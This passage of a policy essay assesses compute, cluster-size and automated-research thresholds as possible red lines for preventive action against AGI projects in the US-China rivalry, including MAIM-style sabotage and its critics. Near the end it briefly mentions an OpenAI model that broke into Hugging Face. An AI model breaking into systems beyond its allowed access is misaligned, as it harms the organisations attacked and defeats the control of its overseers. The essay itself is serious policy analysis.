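The Chinese figures are much less certain than the American ones. American companies disclose a good deal to investors and local officials. SpaceX's stock market filing, for example, gave the number of processors in the first part of Colossus 2. China's biggest data-centre tenant files no such reports, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), and published estimates of the country's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that site's computing capacity at 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

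China may also have larger sites. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* describes one with more than four times the power of any Chinese site in the table, though it notes that Chinese chips do less work per watt. A gigawatt would amount to about half a million H100-equivalents at the ratios Epoch AI found at Horinger and VNET's site, compared with nearly 1.2 million at Colossus 2.

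### How long a large training run takes

Several laws use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for the largest training runs. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If a cluster of 100,000 H100s achieved 40 per cent of its maximum speed, it would reach the threshold in about a month.

Useful speed = 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

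Time needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The same cluster would reach 10²⁵ operations in just under three days. A cluster of 10,000 chips could also reach 10²⁶, but it would need more than nine months.

The result depends partly on how many bits engineers use to store each number. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI uses the faster rate because it thinks most leading training runs use 8 bits. At 40 per cent utilisation, Colossus 2 could complete 10²⁶ operations in about one day at 8 bits or two days at 16. VNET's site would need roughly 12 or 24 days. The largest sites in both countries can therefore cross the highest threshold in these laws within a month.

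### Compute thresholds in law

The main AI laws apply their thresholds to the model and say nothing about the building.

| Law | Training compute | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The developer must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework |
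| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

None of these laws forbids developers from crossing the threshold. Under the European law, a model above the threshold is only presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer can try to persuade the Commission otherwise. Lawmakers chose compute because a developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists.

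A foreign government could not copy this approach, because it cannot measure training compute from satellite images. The total depends on what the chips were doing and for how long, and only the developer has records of that. The laws work because regulators can demand those records and punish a company that falsifies them.

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold for the cluster itself. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports on any cluster that was housed in one data centre, had fast enough connections between its machines, and could perform 10²⁰ operations a second in AI training. That equals the maximum speed of the 100,000 chips in the example above. But the order did not specify how many bits each number should have, so 50,000 chips might have been enough. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

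### Why a finished cluster says little about capability

SpaceXAI owns the largest AI data centre in the world, but OpenAI holds the record scores on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed American investors more than any other Chinese model, came from a fairly small cluster. DeepSeek reported training V3, R1's base model, on 2,048 chips in about two months. That training took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below every threshold in the table. The estimate is six times the number of active parameters (the learned values that V3 uses for each word fragment) multiplied by the number of fragments in the training data. The chips would have needed perhaps 3 megawatts, about 1/400 of the power of Colossus 2.

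Better algorithms are one reason a small cluster can do so much. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years, and a developer could train it in a month on 12,500 chips. After two years, a limit of 100,000 chips would allow a model as capable as one that required 800,000 when the limit began.

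Developers can also divide a training run between sites. Each site trains a copy of the model on a different part of the data, and the sites regularly exchange the resulting updates over fast cables. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each would reach 10²⁶ operations in about a month, plus some time lost to communication. Each site would need only about 15 megawatts, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many sites under 100 megawatts.

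Much of the computing at a large site goes into running finished models for customers. From above, a hall full of chips looks much the same whether they are training a new model or answering users' questions. If a company with a million chips used 90 per cent of them to serve customers, the remaining 100,000 could still carry out the 29-day training run described earlier. It is also hard to tell whose progress the Colossus 2 building represents, since Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists three users: SpaceXAI, its competitor Anthropic, and Cursor, which makes tools for programmers.

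It is also hard to say when Colossus 2 was completed. Builders began clearing the land in February 2025, and the first chips were working by October, with a capacity of 278,000 H100-equivalents. Capacity doubled by April 2026, doubled again in June, and grew by another third by late November. Epoch AI expected more to be ready in early 2027. SpaceXAI could train models from the first stage onwards, so a government that waited for the whole site to be finished would have waited too long.

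An announcement of completion may be misleading too. In August 2026 the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported, in *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab*, that the energy company Envision had completed its Galaxy campus, which it said could support a million graphics processors. Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues visited in September and reported in *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (2026) that Envision had delivered only the first 120-megawatt phase. The rest was under active construction, which they expected to last until the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts the working part at 48,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 per cent of Colossus 2. An American official who relied on the announcement would have badly misjudged the balance of computing power.

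Data centres may become more informative once somebody has built AGI, because their size limits how many copies can run at once. As a hypothetical example, if each copy needs eight chips, a country with a million chips could run 125,000 copies, while one with 800 chips could run only 100. A rival might therefore still want to bomb data centres after AGI arrived, to reduce the number of copies running, even though the knowledge of how to build the system would survive.

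### Whether an arbitrary line could work

One can accept all this and still argue for a limit on cluster size. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is also arbitrary, but drivers understand it well enough to obey it. On this view, a cluster limit could become a manufactured focal point as long as both sides can see it, even if it matches no jump in ability. The comparison with an enrichment plant supports this argument, since the limits in the 2015 Iran deal were also arbitrary and Iran kept to them for several years.

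Large clusters do have one advantage as a marker, which is early warning. Colossus 2 took almost eight months to go from cleared land to its first working chips, and the buildings at Horinger have taken about two years each. A government would have time to protest and negotiate before the chips were switched on. By contrast, OpenAI had already finished training GPT-6 Astra when Greg Brockman said he thought it was AGI.

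The main difficulty is that so many clusters have already passed any obvious threshold. According to Epoch AI, the first site to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents was Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's earlier data centre in Memphis, in September 2024. By June 2026 about two dozen had done so, nearly all of them in the United States. A threshold of one million would have stayed distinctive for little longer, since Colossus 2 passed it in June 2026 and OpenAI's Abilene site in November.

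No government had declared a red line at either number, so these crossings do not prove that a declared line would fail. But a government that drew one at 100,000 today would have to explain why it tolerated two dozen existing sites but would go to war over the next one. China could hardly threaten all the existing sites, and the United States would be asking China to stop at a size that American companies have far exceeded.

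A government could instead set the limit above every existing site, at 3 million, for example. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a company would pass 3 million in mid-2027. The building plans Epoch AI was tracking in June pointed to late 2027 or early 2028, and Epoch AI has since reduced its forecast for one of the largest projects. Rivals would have between half a year and about a year to agree on what the number meant before a company crossed it.

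A limit that applied only to China would leave fewer sites to argue about, but their computing capacity would still be hard to measure. Suppose that in October 2026 the United States had threatened to act against any Chinese data centre above 90,000 H100-equivalents and had relied on Epoch AI's figures. Huawei's site at Wuhu would have crossed the line on 1 November, when its figure rose from 76,000 to 97,000. Five days later it would have been below the line again, even if no chips had been moved, because Epoch AI revised its estimate of the chips inside and cut the figure to 53,000. The estimate for Alibaba's site at Zhangbei fell even further, from about 130,000 in June to 32,000 in Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* in July. American intelligence agencies would probably do better, but they were wrong about what was inside the Chinese plants at Baotou and Lanzhou.

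Electrical power would be easier to check than computing capacity. In November, Epoch AI's estimate of Wuhu's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts, while its estimate of the site's computing capacity almost halved. But a limit set in megawatts would allow more computing as chips became more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months, while the record for computing capacity doubles every seven. Over two years, power would grow about fivefold and computing capacity nearly elevenfold, so each megawatt would provide roughly twice as much computing.

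Any enforced limit would also change what companies build. They could split a large site into several smaller ones, or hide the cooling units that reveal it. Most companies now have little reason to do so, and some advertise the size of their sites. Epoch AI's pictures are so clear partly because nobody is threatening to bomb the sites.

Measurement would be easier if both countries wanted it to succeed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests that satellite images, alongside other methods, could help verify future AI agreements. Inspectors inside a data centre could quickly determine whether it contained H20s or faster chips. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relied on inspections of this kind, which required Iran's consent. A country preparing a preventive attack would not normally have its target's consent to inspect.

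### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Data centres have already come under military attack, though for reasons that had little to do with AGI. In its first retaliation for the American and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026, Iran fired drones and missiles at several Gulf states and damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* dates the strikes to 1 March, while w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* dates the first to 1 March and the other two to 2 March.

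Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. The attacks disrupted about 60 AWS services. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the outages affected banking and payments.

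AWS divides each region into separate zones so that customers can carry on if one fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. It reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. But Chan's (2026) Associated Press report, *Iran's revenge*, described the disruption as localised and limited.

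Iran's stated reasons for the attacks concerned the war. Kahn reports that the Iranian news agency Fars linked the attack to the help such centres gave Iran's enemies, and that the American military uses AWS. On 2 April Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain. In a statement quoted in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026), they called this a response to the killing of Iranians and said the aim was "disabling the terror machine". w.media reported that in July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's site in Bahrain in retaliation for strikes on a nuclear plant, but Amazon's public status page did not confirm the claim.

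The attacks are therefore no evidence of whether a large cluster would trigger a preventive war. Iran was already at war, and it chose working cloud services that its enemies and their allies used. For anyone trying to hold back American AI, a much more obvious target in the region was OpenAI's Stargate UAE, which belongs to the Emirati company G42. Epoch AI later projected that it would reach about 250,000 H100-equivalents by December. In March it was still under construction and had no working chips, so destroying it would not have disrupted the war effort or the region's banks.

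The strikes do show that a country without a modern air force can disable a data centre. But a company can keep copies of a trained model in several countries, so to stop a rival from using a model, an attacker would have to find every copy or destroy most of the chips able to run it.

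## Proposals to set a trigger for action in advance

Several writers think governments should decide in advance when they would attack a data centre to stop the AI project inside it, and announce that decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of this proposal in TIME in 2023, when he called for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI and wrote, as MIRI quotes him, that the countries taking part should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". No government has publicly threatened to attack a data centre for this reason. Iran did attack data centres in the Gulf, but during a war that had already started.

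Yudkowsky's target was a building, which a satellite could find. Later writers have mostly chosen triggers that are closer to what governments fear but much harder to observe. Scientists, legislators and diplomats have also proposed limits that do not rely on force.

### The threat of sabotage

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could overpower every other state, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have good reason to stop the project in either case. The paper predicts that they would respond to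 "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage.

A rival country would begin by spying on the project, and insiders or hackers might then secretly spoil a training run so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, the rival could openly launch a cyberattack on the site's power or cooling, and after that it could bomb the site. Hendrycks and his co-authors want countries to explain these steps to each other beforehand, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a larger war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

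Under this proposal, the trigger for an attack is a bid for dominance, and the rival decides what counts as one. Reaching AGI, a test score or an amount of computing would not in itself set off an attack. The rival has to judge both how far a project could go and what its owners want to do with the result. This is difficult because a company would use much the same chips and code to build a commercial product as to build a weapon for its government.

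The TIME opinion article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* words the trigger differently. It says the United States must promise retaliation against any rival's "destabilizing AI project", especially one that aims for superintelligence. If China had adopted the same rule, it could have acted on it at once, because several American companies say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence. Wang, a co-author of the article, joined Meta in June 2025 to lead one of these efforts.

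### The objections from RAND

Within days, RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that nobody would know when a rival's project had become dangerous enough to attack. For this reason, they feared a hair-trigger balance.

Critics also doubted that the threat was credible. Mazarr wrote that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to block the strike, so the threat would give countries a reason to move faster.

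Another of their objections concerns what the threatened country stands to lose. If it gives up its programme, it loses about as much as if a rival destroys the programme. We can write its choice as a simple inequality. Let V be the value of winning the race, q the chance that sabotage succeeds, and c any cost of sabotage beyond the loss of the programme. If stopping counts as zero, the country does better to carry on whenever:

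(1 − q)V > qc

If c is zero, this holds for any q below 1, so even very reliable sabotage would not deter the country. If sabotage works 80 per cent of the time and V is 100, c has to exceed 25 before stopping is the better choice. A rival that only damages some computers may not inflict that much extra harm, and one that does much more is close to waging war.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, argues that countries would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the MAIM paper acknowledges.

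Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered these critics in September with *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could push states into early or mistaken attacks, but they blame the race to superintelligence for this danger and think it would exist without MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. They also argue that the threat is useful even against a country determined to carry on, because that country would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. But this protection also lowers q, the chance that sabotage works, in the inequality.

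Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They wrote three months after the strikes of June 2025. By the following spring, the comparison looked much less encouraging because inspectors had lost track of Iran's uranium and the United States and Israel had begun a larger war.

The two camps give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI industry so that no one can hope to disable it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, drawing on developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that could look like a drastic escalation. They think a rival that hardens its projects and also dismisses warnings and negotiations has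 confirmed that it is belligerent. If the United States followed Mazarr's advice, a Chinese official who had read Hendrycks and Khoja might conclude that it was preparing a bid for dominance.

### Automated AI research as the line

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does have a red line, which they place at "intelligence recursion", defined as "fully autonomous AI research and development". This differs from current practice, in which AI assists human researchers. They reject AGI as a threshold because they consider it vacuous. They write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI by themselves.

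They chose this line because research might then become very fast. Suppose AI does a share p of the work at s times human speed, while people do the rest at their old pace. If each step has to wait for the one before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI works 100 times as fast as people, it gives the following results.

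| Share of the work done by AI | Speed of research compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

In AI research, most of the acceleration would come in the last few percentage points of automation. Uranium enrichment follows the opposite pattern, since a plant does most of the work before the uranium reaches 5 per cent enrichment. Full automation is therefore closer to a natural threshold than a limit of 5,000 centrifuges or 100,000 chips. But the formula that predicts this acceleration leaves out computing power. Experiments need chips, and if the chips are already in use, a hundred times as many ideas will not produce a hundred times as many results.

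The table also shows how a developer could stay just below the threshold. A company whose staff still did 1 per cent of the work could truthfully deny that its research was fully autonomous, even though the research was progressing at half the maximum speed. In 1969 Joseph Sisco worried that Israel might finish every part of a bomb except the "last wire". A developer could similarly stop just short of full autonomy by having a human approve each experiment with one click.

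Outsiders would struggle to tell when a company had crossed this red line. The evidence would be in the company's internal records of who chose the experiments, wrote the code and judged the results. A spy or defector might supply some of these records, but the data center would look the same in satellite photographs. OpenAI aims to have an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, so a rival that adopted this red line would know roughly when it might be crossed. But the rival would have to rely largely on OpenAI's word about whether the company had succeeded.

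Rivals may also have too little time to respond. David Abecassis, a critic of the line, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months to years. Suppose a rival needs 60 days to notice the recursion, confirm it and act. If research runs at twice the old pace, the leading country makes four months' worth of progress in that time. At ten times the old pace, it makes 20 months' worth, and at a hundred times, more than 16 years' worth. The line therefore leaves enough time only if recursion is much less explosive than the line's critics fear. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the line may prove too late, and say that inspections could then help states enforce earlier ones.

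They also argue that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. They add that courts enforce vague words such as "reasonable" every day.

The legal comparison is weak because a judge decides what was reasonable, and there is no such judge between the United States and China. The cyber example is better, but it also shows a limit of vague threats. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport organisations, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a future conflict. The United States did not treat this as an attack. A vague threat may have deterred China from destroying the grid, but it did not deter China from preparing to do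 so. A government that fears a rival's superintelligence would want to stop the rival at the preparation stage.

### Jacob Stokes's study of a race with China

The debate over MAIM was mostly about whether states should make such threats. In *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington, asked how the United States should prepare for the decision itself. Stokes, a former member of President Obama's national security staff, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and considers what the United States and China might then do. He does not predict when AGI will arrive.

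Stokes divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. He warns that the phases might blur together if AGI's emergence is "neither discrete nor observable". This would affect a decision to attack more than most, because in Bas and Coe's model a preventive attack makes sense when the rival is on the cusp, the phase a government would find hardest to recognise. Washington might believe that China was on the cusp while Beijing believed that both countries were still years away.

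He recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and "key performance thresholds" for the most advanced systems. He also proposes an exercise based on imagined crises, to explore at what point Washington might try to block a Chinese AGI project and by what means. The exercise could help officials distinguish a threshold for warning from a threshold for attack.

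Parts of the study weaken the case for attacking at all. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because the country that had it would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence, and might fail. He also finds that AGI is not the guiding aim of China's AI community as it is in Silicon Valley, though Beijing is giving it higher priority. An American president could therefore bomb a country that was not racing to build AGI.

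Stokes still wants the government to consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, including strikes before China has AGI. He calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, as quoted in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* on the French website Developpez.com. According to Wilkins, Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

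The study also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer China's technology if China reaches AGI first. Theft requires much less certainty than bombing, because stealing a model that turns out to be ordinary wastes some effort, while a mistaken air strike could start a war between nuclear powers.

On 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Stokes told an online audience that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight in Washington, warned that any strike on Chinese data centres would risk a war with tragic consequences. He called it extremely reckless to attack them over how China might use them. This objection would apply even if analysts could measure a system's abilities perfectly, because a very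 capable system could still be used peacefully.

The next day, the Chinese news site 观察者网 took up Hartung's criticism in *"鲁莽至极"，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), whose title roughly means "'Extremely reckless': US think tank proposes attacking Chinese data centres". The article acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a decision by the American government, but argued that openly discussing such strikes poisons the atmosphere and that competition in technology is no reason to declare war. Planning for a trigger thus does harm even if no one adopts one, because the other side reads the plans.

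### Measuring a level or a gap

Anyone who follows Stokes's advice to track thresholds has to decide whether to measure China's abilities alone or compare them with America's. Stokes's colleague Daniel Remler prefers to measure them alone. In *Red Lines* (2026), he argues that a Chinese system able to run a cyber campaign by itself threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better. His recommendations include testing, public warnings and cooperation with allies, but not force. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each new Chinese model's release. By June 2026 the department had published only three, all weeks or months late.

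*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues instead that superintelligence has no discrete threshold. It argues that the size of the gap is what matters, and that China would be unlikely to lose its standing as a great power if its AI always remained nearly as good as America's.

A gap is an awkward red line because it depends on both countries' progress. If China drew a line at a two-year American lead, the United States could cross it without building anything new, because Chinese companies had fallen behind. American restrictions on chip exports might have the same effect. But a gap has one advantage for peace, since the weaker country can close it by catching up, which costs far less than a war.

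### Limits that do not rely on force

On 22 September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former leaders and other public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. They asked governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. They left the choice of limits to governments but gave examples, such as bans on letting AI control nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without permission.

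A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligence and any system with one of several listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

According to CNAS, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. After another summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

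These three efforts differ in how anyone would learn of a violation and what would happen next.

| Effort | Who would notice | Likely evidence | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call | National regulators, perhaps with international inspectors | Audits and tests of AI systems | Penalties that governments have yet to agree |
| Sanders and Casar bill | American officials | Developers' records and tests for the listed traits | Legal penalties for the developer |
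| American and Chinese talks | The country where an incident began, or the one it harmed | Each country's own account | Discussion between the two governments |

Some of the limits in the Global Call are simple enough to become focal points. "No AI control of nuclear weapons," for example, is as simple as Schelling's rule of no poison gas. But it is hard to verify, because no country would willingly let foreigners examine the software in its nuclear command system. By early December 2026, the United States and China were far from the comprehensive agreement that the signatories wanted by the end of the year.

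Under the Sanders and Casar bill, American officials could demand a company's records and judges could settle what a "precursor" is, neither of which a foreign government can do. But a list of traits can be too broad, and the magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. A limit on cluster size would face the same difficulty. Also in November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

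Casar's narrower ban is very close to the line that Hendrycks and Khoja want to enforce by sabotage. Chinese and Western scientists chose a similar line in Beijing in March 2024, when they agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. People with quite different aims have drawn the line at automated AI research, which makes it the best candidate for a focal point proposed so far, though they have not settled how much human assistance is enough.

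An American ban would bind only developers under American law. If prosecutors charged a company with building a forbidden system, they would publicly confirm to Beijing that the system existed. The State Department refused to confirm Israel's bomb in 1975 because it feared the effect that confirmation would have abroad. Prosecutors might face similar pressure to stay silent.

The talks between Washington and Beijing have produced no red line. After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

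An incident channel can still reduce the danger of a mistake. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, so that neither would mistake an accident for an attack. AI could cause similar confusion. If the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese bank instead, American officials could have used such a channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered an attack, though Chinese officials would have had to decide whether to believe them.

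Some Chinese experts want these talks to go further. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that AI safety should be an important topic in high-level meetings between the two countries because instability from AI can spread across borders. NIPP (2026), published in the journal series of an American defence policy institute, opposes applying arms control methods to AI. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, which governments cannot count and cap like missiles, and that China would gain from slowing everyone else down while it catches up. This is a serious objection to limiting computing power or the number of models, but a weaker one to reporting accidents, which requires no counting.

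### Whether an agreed line would make war less likely

A clear line could prevent a war by showing a country where to stop, but it could also give an attacker the public justification it now lacks. Suppose, using invented figures, that without a line a country has a 60 per cent chance of building a system its rival finds intolerable, and that the rival then has a 5 per cent chance of attacking. The risk of war is 3 per cent. If the rival declares a red line, the chance that the country crosses it falls to 20 per cent, but the chance that the rival then attacks rises to 30 per cent, because it has staked its reputation and can point to a broken rule. The risk of war doubles to 6 per cent.

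With these figures, the line would make war less likely only if it cut the chance of a crossing below 10 per cent. If there were also a 5 per cent chance that the rival wrongly believed a crossing had occurred, and it was as likely to attack then as after a real crossing, the risk of war would rise by 1.5 percentage points.

MAIM does badly on this calculation. Its triggers are hard to observe, so false alarms would be common, and one of its aims is to make attacks easier to justify. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state's pursuit of dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. They expect that once security experts grasp the danger, states will have little difficulty justifying sabotage to their citizens and other governments. They may be right about the danger, but a government that had misread the evidence could use the same widely accepted justification.

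A line that both countries accept would be safer than one that either imposes by threat, because each would have agreed to it in return for something and so would have more reason to respect it. North Korea kept to its plutonium freeze for eight years under such an agreement. Inspectors would also make false alarms less likely. But an attacker has a stronger case when the other country has broken an agreement than when it has ignored a threat. Israel bombed Iran the day after the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement. Such a breach can make allies less willing to object to an attack, though it does not make the attack legal.

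Much therefore depends on what the agreement promises a country that stays within the limits. Mazarr's proposed pledge not to pre-empt a rival's AI progress could help, although he offered it as an alternative to MAIM. The United States and China could each promise not to sabotage the other's AI projects as long as inspectors confirmed that people still directed the research. Both would then have a reason to stay within the limits and a way to prove that they had. But the inspectors would need to read the internal records of each country's most valuable research projects, and competing companies and intelligence services would want to know what they had seen.
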